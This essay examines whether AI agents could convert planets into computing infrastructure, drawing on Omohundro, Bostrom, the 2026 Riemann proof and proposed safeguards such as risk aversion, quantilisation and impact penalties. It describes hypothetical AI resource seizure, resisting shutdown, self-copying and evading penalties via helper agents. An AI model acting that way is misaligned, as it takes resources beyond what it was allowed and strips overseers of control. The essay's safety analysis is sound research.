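# Could the drive for computing power consume everything else? Scenarios, mechanisms and evidence

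## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a drive for more computing power could in time consume everything else. Farmland, ore and rivers, and eventually whole planets, would go into computers and the systems that supply them, leaving nothing for anyone to enjoy. The classic illustration starts with a harmless request for a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The AI calculates that it has too few computers, so it takes over the rest of the world's computers, then uses mines, factories and power stations to build more. People die because the AI takes the land their fields and cities occupy, and its goal includes nothing about keeping them alive.

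### From Minsky to Bostrom

The example goes back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The usual source is a second-hand account in the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. Russell and Norvig write that the program might take all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had already discussed a larger version in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long proposal for building AI that stays benevolent. In his version, the machine converts the matter of the whole solar system and exterminates humanity in the process.

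In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the anecdote in "The Basic AI Drives", arguing that systems with many different aims would tend to acquire resources unless somebody specifically counteracted the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the outcome "infrastructure profusion" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Bostrom defines infrastructure profusion as an AI turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and thereby preventing humanity from realising its potential. This extended the scenario from a planet to everything a spacecraft could reach, but the mechanism was much the same as Minsky's.

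Bostrom's chapter places infrastructure profusion in a family of "malignant" failures. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, explains that a malignant failure involves human extinction, so nobody gets a second try, and that it presupposes a good deal of success, because only an unprecedentedly competent machine could fail so badly. The neighbouring case in the chapter is "perverse instantiation", where the machine does what its makers asked in a way they would hate. For example, a machine told to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles. In the Riemann case, by contrast, a proof of the hypothesis is exactly what the makers wanted, and all the damage comes from the machine's preparations for finding it.

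For that reason, one well-known objection only partly applies. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the reading-group guide quotes at length, argues that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being clever is different from wanting to dominate. This is a fair objection to stories about machines that crave power, but Minsky's machine is built to find a proof and takes the planet because the planet is useful for that. A reader commenting below the guide made a better objection, questioning whether anyone would build a mind to maximise a single quantity. People mostly settle for good enough and move on to the next problem. Another reader replied that human minds are the messy product of natural selection, and that somebody who writes a mind from scratch could well give it a single measure. The two readers disagree about how people will build AI systems,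 which no thought experiment can settle.

### Terms

In this field, computing power is called compute. The term covers both the number of operations that machines can carry out and the chips, buildings and energy they need. To forecast the weather in finer geographic detail, a weather service needs more compute, which in practice means a bigger computer room and a higher electricity bill.

Optimisation means searching for the actions that score highest on a fixed measure. For example, a route planner that scores routes only by travel time will send lorries past a primary school at half past eight if that is the quickest way, because its measure doesn't include children's safety.

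An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. For example, someone who loves the sea may spend two years saving for a boat. Sailing is the final goal and saving is instrumental, so they would stop saving if a friend gave them the boat.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. For example, a person who wants to open a bakery and one who wants to buy a house may both save money. In Bostrom's formulation, an instrumental goal is convergent if reaching it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Compute looks like a strong candidate, because a machine that thinks by computing can use more of it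 to plan almost anything. The thesis is not about which final goals machines will have.

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. A laptop is mostly casing, battery and screen, with a few thin chips that do the calculating, whereas all of the matter in computronium would contribute to computing. The largest designs, called matrioshka brains, would surround a star with shells of computers.

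The scenario is peculiar because the computing in it is purely instrumental. Every machine on the converted planet helps to build other machines, powers them, or raises a score, such as the probability that the proof contains no mistake. The chain of machines keeps growing, but nobody reads the proof, and no other being gains anything from it. Ordinary economies also contain long chains of means, but those chains eventually serve people. A quarry supplies a cement works, which supplies a power station, which heats a kitchen where someone eats dinner.

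Such a planet might still have inhabitants of a kind, if some of the programs running on it mattered morally. Bostrom's third malignant failure, "mind crime", covers this possibility. An AI might, for example, simulate human beings to study their psychology and then delete them. If some of the programs could suffer, the outcome would be worse than an empty planet. But if the computers ran lives worth living, the planet would have some value in itself, however desolate it looked from outside.

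### The proof of November 2026

The problem at the centre of the story, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which has a finite value when s is a complex number with real part above 1. Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Where these zeros lie determines how far the count of primes up to a given number can differ from its expected value. Hundreds of papers had worked out what would follow if Riemann was right.

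Claude had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's August post *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased research version of the model to "take a real stab" at it. The model came up with 650 ideas and tried them, but none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model with their own subtasks, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, and led to a better partial result. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann conjectured, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did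 not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

The next step came from a competitor, OpenAI, which announced on 6 October that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians regarded this as a stepping stone to the Riemann hypothesis itself, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge's own timeline runs from that date to 16 November, so the decisive phase took about six weeks. The announcement of the full proof, which thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces in part, describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the matching situation for the actual problem. Claude then went well beyond what Alpöge could have done alone. This was again an unreleased version of Claude, according to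 The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected value. The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below x^(1/2+9ε), where ε is as small as one likes, throughout long windows from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y arbitrarily large. Nearly all the difficulty sits here. The tools include chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry a function with one kind of symmetry over to another kind.
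2. Suppose that some zero had a real part greater than 1/2. A Mellin transform, an integral that translates rates of growth into points where a function becomes infinite, would turn this zero into such a point, and the bound from the first step leaves no room for it.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2. Since none lies to the right of the line, none lies to the left.

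Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, rather than as a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the whole proof.

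Checking the proof took surprisingly little equipment. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space. One checker finished in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64, so a single large server could run either. These figures cover only the checking and do not show how much computing the search took. The code also shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Human understanding of the proof is less complete than the machine check. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives mathematicians a short derivation but does not derive one arithmetic bound.

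Minsky's thought experiment needs a problem too hard for the available computers, and until November the Riemann hypothesis looked like a safe choice. A person and an AI then proved it on existing machines, which removes that factual premise. Forecasters, the mathematician Terence Tao and Claude had all badly misjudged how near the proof was. The forecasters' median date was in the 2040s as late as July and was still 2035 a week before the announcement. Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement, and Claude, answering a question about a 40-day window, gave odds of 0.05%.

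That misjudgement is only slightly reassuring, because the machine in the story acts on its own estimate of how much computing it needs. If such estimates can be this pessimistic, an agent might start converting a continent into computing hardware to solve a problem that a few data centres could have handled.

The August failure may be more telling, because it resembles the point where Minsky's machine goes looking for more computers. Claude had been given a famous problem and a vague instruction, and had reached 650 dead ends. It wrote up the lesser result it had found and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It was Sumner who pushed it to continue, mostly with messages like "keep going". This is a single case, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude could have obtained more computers and chose not to.

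The success in November also has no bearing on the parts of the scenario that worry people most. Work on a proof ends when a checker accepts it, but an instruction to make some quantity as large as possible has no natural end. Bostrom holds that even modest-looking goals can be open-ended, because an agent can always use more resources to make sure it has succeeded. A system that answers prompts inside a company's data centre also provides little evidence about one that could seize power stations. Finally, the proof did depend on a very large expansion of computing, but companies had undertaken it for commercial reasons, and nobody had to expand it further for the work on the zeta function.

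Yudkowsky drew a darker lesson. In a post that thezvi quotes, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, short of weapons grade but on the way there. The reasoning is that the methods should carry over to any task with a definite test of success, and that making AI better at making AI is such a task. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes this reading seriously but also considers the possibility that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that models that solve the hardest problems could still struggle to plan a wedding. Both readings are about capability. The proof is strong evidence that AI systems can do extraordinary intellectual work, and the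 scenario requires capability of that order. The scenario also requires a certain sort of goal and access to the physical world, and the proof provides little evidence about either.

### Three possible drivers

Minsky, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all describe scenarios driven by a single machine. The same end state could come about without one. In an economy where machines build, power and operate other machines, computing might expand simply because firms that expand outcompete those that hold back, even if no one intends the overall result. Or people might choose it because they value computation itself or the things it could run, and have the means to bring it about. These three routes depend on different assumptions.

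| Driver | Who wants the expansion | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that wants compute as a means | The agent, for the sake of some other goal | A goal that more compute keeps serving; the ability to get machines, energy and materials without human consent; nobody able to stop it in time |
| An automated economy | No one, as a whole | Production that needs little human labour; competition that punishes restraint; demand that no longer depends on human customers |
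| Deliberate human choice | People who want as much computation as possible | Enough wealth or power to act on the wish; opponents who are too weak, too few or indifferent |

Some agents would not meet the first condition in the agent's row because, as *Superintelligence 12* notes, some preferences do not reward ambitious investment. An agent with a short time horizon, or a goal that is easy to fulfil, gains little from spending years building power stations instead of pursuing its goal directly. Risk aversion may have a similar effect. Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, is therefore not enough to produce infrastructure profusion, since a misaligned system might have a goal that requires few resources.

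In the row for the economy, the condition about demand matters most. As long as people are the final customers, their wishes put some limit on what is worth building, and an economy that built over the land that feeds its customers would lose its sales. That limit disappears only if machines, or firms that machines run, come to buy mostly from one another.

Deliberate choice differs from the other cases because somebody gets what they want. Whether the result is purely instrumental depends on what the computers run. If they run minds with good lives, it is not, and the dispute is about whether those lives justify the loss of everything else. If the builders value the number of operations itself, people will have chosen much the same fate for the planet as in Minsky's story.

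The routes can also combine. An automated economy could build the data centres, and an agent could later take control of them without having to do the slow and conspicuous work of construction itself. All three routes require that it be physically possible to convert matter and energy into computers on such a scale, and they fail if governments or others enforce a limit on computing.

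## Why an agent with almost any goal could want more computing power

Minsky's machine wants computers because its makers gave it a very hard problem. Omohundro made the broader claim that a machine with a harmless goal would want them too. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference speech, he said that even a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care.

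### The chess robot's reasons

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose one final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to search for good moves, and it could use money to pay for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against hacking or bank robbery, so it would judge both only by how many extra games they would help it win.

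Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies drives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. We would not normally say that people have a drive to fill in tax returns, although most do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. An agent could likewise seek computing power because it serves its other goals, without craving it.

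Both arguments are about an agent that maximises expected utility. For each action, the agent averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it picks the action with the highest average. Real AI systems may not resemble such an agent.

Speed is the most obvious benefit. With twice the computing power, the robot can examine twice as many positions before its clock runs out. It can also plan better away from the board, such as when choosing which tournaments to enter. Omohundro adds that improving the search method takes resources only once and then helps in every later game, so the robot should make such improvements early. Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligence could use more hardware to run faster or for longer.

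Bostrom also describes agents for whom extra thinking is not worth the resources it takes. One with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Which mental abilities are useful depends on the goal and the situation. Bostrom predicts a very strong desire for them only when an agent has fairly open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

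Backups give the robot another reason to want computers. Damage is usually local, so Omohundro expects such a system to store copies of its data in several places and perhaps to run whole copies of itself. A fire in one building would then not stop it from playing chess. It would also want to protect its computers against intruders and to detect people who try to deceive it. These uses do not depend on how hard the robot's task is. Even a robot that already beats every opponent, and so gains nothing from deeper search, may still gain something from a third copy in another country.

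One of Omohundro's principles is that an efficient agent divides its resources so that the last unit put into each use contributes equally to its goals, because otherwise it could gain by moving some from one use to another. The chess robot would therefore stop buying processors when a spare power supply would help it more. This limits the share of its resources that goes into computing, but not the total amount of computing it acquires.

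### An agent that cares about one planet

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no rivals would have reason to want more computing power than it needs to run its own mind. An agent that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet, would still have reason to gather resources elsewhere. It could use them to build computers that calculate better ways of using the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it.

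The argument depends more on expansion taking few resources than on it bringing large benefits. Bostrom assumes that the agent can eventually build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to other star systems and make copies of themselves from the material they find. The agent then needs to build only one successful probe, because the copies can spread to further systems. The thousandth star system may improve the calculations about the home planet only very slightly, but reaching it uses almost none of the agent's existing resources.

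The assumption matters because developing the first probe takes resources. Suppose it would use up 1% of the planet's resources, and all the computing it eventually made possible would improve the use of the planet by 0.1%. The agent would not build the probe. Bostrom's conclusion follows when the technology is mature enough for the gain to exceed the resources used, and nobody knows how much further computing could improve the use of a planet.

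### Build first, compute later

For an agent with a single large job, simple arithmetic shows when it pays to gather machines before starting. Suppose that the job would take W years on the machines the agent has today, and that its capacity doubles every T years as long as it does nothing but build. If it builds for k years and then computes, it finishes after

k + W / 2^(k/T) years.

Each extra month of building delays the start of the computing by a month but also shortens the computing, at first by much more than a month and later by less. The total time is shortest if building stops when an extra month of it would save exactly one month of computing. This happens at k = T × log₂(W × ln 2 / T), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

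If W = 1,000 and T = 1, the agent should build for about 9.4 years, by which time it has 693 times its original capacity. The job then takes 1.44 years, so the agent finishes after about 11 years instead of 1,000. The table gives the best plan for jobs of other sizes, again with capacity doubling every year.

| Time the job would take on today's machines | Best time to spend building | Time until the job is finished |
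|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | 1 year |
| 2 years | 0.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 years | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 100 years | 6.1 years | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 years | 9.4 years | 10.9 years |
| 1,000,000 years | 19.4 years | 20.8 years |

Whenever building more machines first would finish the job sooner, the computing stage lasts the same 1.44 years. An agent with a million-year job would therefore spend almost all its time building machines and work on the problem itself only in the last 17 months. It would need only ten more years than an agent with a thousand-year job, but a thousand times as many machines. An agent that overestimated the size of its job a thousandfold would spend those ten extra years building machines it didn't need.

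An agent finishes a job sooner by expanding first only if the job would take longer than T/ln 2, or about 1.44T, at its current capacity, where T is the time it needs to double that capacity. If new factories and power stations took three years to double the agent's capacity, it would start any job shorter than about 4.3 years immediately. An agent that takes over existing computers may double its capacity much faster than one that has to build. If it could do so every day, it would finish any job longer than about 35 hours sooner by expanding first.

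*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, applies this calculation to researchers who can buy a computer now or wait for a better one. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so waiting gets a job done sooner only if the job would take more than 26 months on a computer bought now. For a job of 41.2 months, researchers who wait a year before buying finish about three months earlier than if they had started at once. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a study of stars that used a parallel computer built by the research team, later reported that its calculations fell below the 26-month threshold, so the team had been right not to wait.

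The formula is the same, but the astronomers build nothing during their year off because the chip industry does it for them. Wanting more computing power later is therefore different from wanting to seize land for it now. An agent might wait, rent, buy, build or steal, depending on the resources each option would require and how quickly it would increase the agent's capacity. The formula also applies only if the agent is in a hurry. If it does not care when the job is finished and nobody is likely to interrupt it, it can leave the old machines running for a thousand years.

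Steady doubling is also an optimistic assumption. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of scientific computing, repeats the astronomers' calculation and warns that Moore's law, the historical pattern of regular doubling, is an extrapolation that must fail at some point. An agent that builds its own machines would eventually run short of sites, metals or power, and if it can foresee this, its best plan includes less building.

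### Thirty-two paperclips

Giving machines modest goals would not necessarily avoid the danger. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It may have miscounted, or one of the paperclips may not meet the specification, so it can always check once more.

Suppose, for example, that success has a value of 1 and that the agent starts with a doubt of 1 in 1,000 that the job is done. Each check, including the repair of any fault it finds, cuts the doubt tenfold. The first check therefore raises the expected value by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and the third by 0.000009. If checking subtracts nothing from the expected value, another check is always worth making and the agent never stops. If each check subtracts 0.000001, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would add only 0.0000009.

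Even a very small loss from each check sharply limits how many the agent makes. If the loss were a thousand times smaller, at one billionth of the goal's value, the agent would make only three more checks. But the loss has to matter to the agent. Using electricity that a hospital needs is no loss to an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips, and since it has finished making them, it has no better use for the electricity itself. Bostrom therefore claims only that the testing goes on as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

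The tenfold reduction is also an idealisation. Recounting with a faulty camera removes little doubt after the first few attempts, and recounting cannot reveal whether the customer meant a different sort of paperclip. In the book that followed, Bostrom suggests that an agent might respond to such remote doubts by building a huge computer to clarify its thinking. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the argument for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, was unsure what to make of this, writing that outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable once a very advanced AI exists. The argument is sound for an agent that maximises expected utility, has free resources and always finds another useful check. Most proposals for avoiding the problem try to change one of those conditions.

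### Costs and rivals

Bostrom describes some circumstances in which expansion is not worthwhile. Agents may do better to use what they have directly for their goals if they lack the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, or if they compete with others of similar power. An agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. Even without rivals, an agent might leave a technology undeveloped because it has no use for it, because developing it would take too many resources, or because of a promise it has made.

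None of these is a dependable safeguard. Costs fall as technology improves, and Bostrom's argument is mainly about what happens after that. Rivals make resources harder to get, but they also give an agent reason to hurry, because whoever takes a resource first can keep others from using it. Bostrom admits that an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist would face strategic problems that nobody fully understands, and that these might substantially qualify his argument.

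Designers could instead add a penalty to the goal itself. Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 12* suggested a fixed limit on the energy an agent may use or the matter it may move. Either a penalty or a limit would work well for the paperclip agent if it covered everything the agent caused, but that is hard to define. For instance, an agent that persuades a company to build a data centre has used almost no energy of its own.

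### Short horizons and discounting

An agent that cares only about the next five years has no reason to start on the thousand-year job, since even the best plan takes eleven years. A gentler way to shorten an agent's outlook is to have it discount the future, so that a benefit counts for a fixed percentage less with each year of delay. This might eventually end the expansion into space, because an agent that spreads no faster than light adds a shrinking percentage to its territory each year, while the yearly discount stays the same.

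Bostrom replies that discounting reduces the value of the resources spent as well as the resources gained. Suppose that launching a probe takes 1 unit of resources and brings in 10 units fifty years later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, those 10 units are worth 3.7 at the time of launch, so the probe is worth sending. The same is true of a probe launched in 100 million years. Discounting from the launch date back to today makes both the resources spent and the return almost worthless, but it shrinks them by the same factor, so the return is still worth 3.7 times the resources spent.

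Discounting therefore does not stop an expansion that is worthwhile at each step, but it can prevent one from starting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the 10 units are worth 0.87 at launch, so the agent never sends the probe. Bostrom accepts in another footnote that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment in new technology.

The reply is also weaker for the agent that cares about a single planet, because that agent needs the results of its distant calculations at home. Those results can't travel faster than light, so the delay grows with distance. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an answer that takes 1,000 years to arrive is worth about one twenty-thousandth of the same answer today. Beyond some distance, more computers would not be worth having, although there could still be a great many planets within that distance.

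Developers can make AI systems more short-sighted by training them so that nothing that happens after a time limit affects how they learn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, describes such training. A system trained this way gets no reward for preparations whose benefits come after the limit. The plan cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, who combined this training with an overseer's approval of individual steps. The combination prevented some forms of multi-step cheating, including one in a programming task. This method depends on an overseer who can tell which steps are good. It also gives up a source of long-range skill, and customers will want AI systems to carry out long projects. A short horizon offers little protection where the agent can get more computing power quickly, as in the example of the capacity that doubles every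 day.

### Risk aversion

People rarely try to take over the world, perhaps partly because they would be risking a comfortable life for riches they could hardly use. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have a similar attitude to resources, including money and compute, so that each additional unit is worth less to them than the one before. In the paper's running example, the utility of owning w dollars' worth of resources is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and never goes above 1.

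Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe and will get nothing if it fails. It could instead cooperate with people, who it thinks are 51% likely to pay as promised. It will cooperate for a promised payment of about $394, or around ten cents a day when spread out over time. An AI indifferent to risk would want more than half the universe. The exact degree of risk aversion hardly matters, because a coefficient 10,000 times smaller raises the payment to $3.94 million, which a company might well pay for the work of a superintelligence.

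Payment cannot deter an AI that is almost sure to win. If it has a 99% chance of seizing everything and puts the chance of payment at 95%, no sum is large enough, because even an infinite payment has a utility of no more than 1. An AI that is too risk-averse might choose a near-certain theft of $10 over a larger but less certain wage. Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that takes over to make the future more predictable, but calculate that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive. The proposal removes the temptation to gamble for a planet, but a risk-averse AI still prefers more resources to fewer, so it would still be tempted to take computing power when doing so is easy and safe.

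No model can be trained on a real opportunity to take over the world, so the training would have to carry over from small gambles to an enormous one. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* on four language models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote descriptions of a character for whom money, compute and other assets quickly lose their appeal, and trained the models to behave as if such a description were always in front of them. Then they asked the models to choose between gambles with imaginary money.

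The results were uneven. In the standard version of the test, the Gemma models behaved almost exactly as they did with the description in view, and their caution carried over strongly from money to hours of graphics processor time. The Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, however, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. The larger Gemma model turned down good bets on every question that tested for excessive caution. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for short-term rewards, which might make long building projects less attractive but also shows how imprecise the method is. The experiments suggest that developers can shift a model's attitude to compute in hypothetical choices, which are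 far removed from a real decision about whether to acquire more of it.

### Accepting a good-enough result

Satisficing means accepting any result above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing agent asked for paperclips might stop once it expects to have made at least nine. This may remove the need for a planet full of computers, depending on what has to pass the threshold.

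Suppose an agent accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips meets a target of ten. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so the agent may accept it, although it will almost certainly end up with none. The rule also gives the agent no reason to prefer buying a box of wire to seizing a steelworks if both plans meet the target.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong described a further problem. An agent that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximiser is an easy way to pass its threshold. A reader gave the example of Sally, a game show contestant who wants an expected nine paperclips. She will toss a coin and get eight if she loses. If she wins, the host will offer her nine, and if she refuses those, she will get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only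 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to exactly nine. Other readers objected that this depends on the definition of a satisficer, and Armstrong agreed that the discussion involved two definitions. One reader thought the more likely danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper, which would carry on after the satisficer was content.

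On the other definition, the agent values only the first nine paperclips. It rejects the one-in-a-million gamble and has no reason to rewrite itself. But it is still a maximiser with a modest goal, so the argument about the 32 paperclips applies to it. It can always become a little more certain of having nine.

A designer might therefore tell the agent to stop when it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom replies, in Danaher's summary, that nobody knows how the agent would choose to reach 95%. It might not pick the method a person would find natural. This objection is weaker than the others because it shows only that the agent could do something extravagant and gives no reason why it would.

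### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called quantilisation that does favour the box of wire. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains how it works. The designers start with a collection of actions, each weighted by, for example, how likely a human is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good one, even without knowing which is rotten.

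Taylor proved that an agent picking from the top 10% takes any given action at most ten times as often as it appears in the original collection, which limits the damage the agent can do. Suppose that a human employee would seize somebody else's computers in one task out of a million. If seizing computers ranked highest, a maximiser would do it every time, but an agent picking from the top 10% would do it in at most one task out of 100,000. Picking from the top 1% would raise that limit to one in 10,000.

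The limit is only as good as the collection it starts from, and *Embedded Agency* raises the problem of where a trustworthy collection would come from. If the collection describes what companies do, buying more servers is an ordinary action. MIRI notes that the rule also works badly when the agent has to choose repeatedly. Suppose a plan involves six purchases, each of which a human would make one time in ten. Humans would make all six only once in a million times, but if each purchase fills the top 10% at its step, the agent is certain to make them all. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisation among the decision rules in its formal results on power-seeking.

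Google DeepMind writes in its plan that making agents optimise less strongly would weaken their planning on every task, including harmless ones, and that it does not expect this to be a cost-effective safeguard. A company with a quantilising product could lose customers to one whose product optimises more strongly.

### Penalties for side effects

A last group of proposals lets the agent look for the best plan but subtracts points for disturbing the world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, develops a version called attainable utility preservation. The agent has a main goal and a set of other goals used only for measurement. For every action, it estimates how much its ability to achieve those other goals would change compared with doing nothing, and it loses points for the change. Computing power is useful for so many things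 that acquiring a lot of it would change the agent's abilities a great deal and so bring a large penalty.

Suppose that taking over a data centre would raise the agent's chance of completing a proof by 0.001 and its average ability to reach the other goals by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the penalty's weight is more than 0.002, the takeover is not worth it. Turner tested the method in small simulated worlds, where agents did choose actions that kept their options intact.

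Designers still have to choose the penalty's weight, the other goals and what counts as doing nothing. The agent takes the data centre if the weight is too low and avoids useful work if it is too high, since getting better at one task often makes a system better at others. Because the penalty applies to the agent's own abilities, the agent could escape most of it by having a separate machine gather the computers and finish the proof. Omohundro warned in the 2008 talk of a similar evasion, in which a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build another agent to run the changed version.

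## A mathematical model of an agent that takes resources from places it does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal argument into a small mathematical model and proved when an agent would take resources from a place it does not care about. They say the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes that argument's assumptions explicit.

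Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model covers whether an agent would take resources but leaves open how it would get them. They use a comparison to chess to answer some critics who doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence would do. A person who plays a much stronger program can't guess its next move but can be fairly sure it will win.

### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into n separate regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action there. The region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action may use up resources, return them or yield new ones. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources.

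Resources in the model include energy, matter, machines and techniques. The model can also represent space travel, by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until the agent has obtained a spacecraft.

The agent gives each region's state a value and adds the values up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent judges plans only by their final state. It knows how every action will turn out, and it picks a plan with the highest final U among those its resources allow.

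The theorems use three definitions:

- An agent is **indifferent to a region** if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Somebody could turn the region from forest into car park without changing the agent's total.
- A **null action** yields no resources beyond those the agent put into it. It may improve its own region but cannot help any other.
- A **cheap lunch** is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something new. If it needs no resources to start with, it is a free lunch.

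Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch" because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Their definition is narrower than this, since it requires every step to return what went into it.

### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region i, and region i has a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent's best plan does not use elsewhere, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from region i.

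The proof is to add the lunch to the best plan. The agent never has fewer resources than before, so it can still do everything it had planned in the other regions. What happens in region i doesn't change the total utility, so the enlarged plan is as good as the original. This is a weak result, because leaving the region alone may be just as good. But to be sure that the agent would stay away, one would have to rule out every such lunch.

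**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest utility the agent can achieve in the other regions without drawing on region i. Suppose some plan b for the other regions has utility U(b) > u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources for it. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal plan takes new resources from there.

The proof compares two totals. A plan that takes nothing from region i achieves at most u in the other regions, while combining the lunch with b achieves more than u there. Region i adds the same constant to both totals, so a plan that leaves its resources alone cannot be optimal.

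**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region i, and let Δuᵢ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal plan still takes new resources from region i.

Here the agent loses at most Δuᵢ, which happens if region i goes from the state the agent values most to the one it values least. The agent gains more than that elsewhere.

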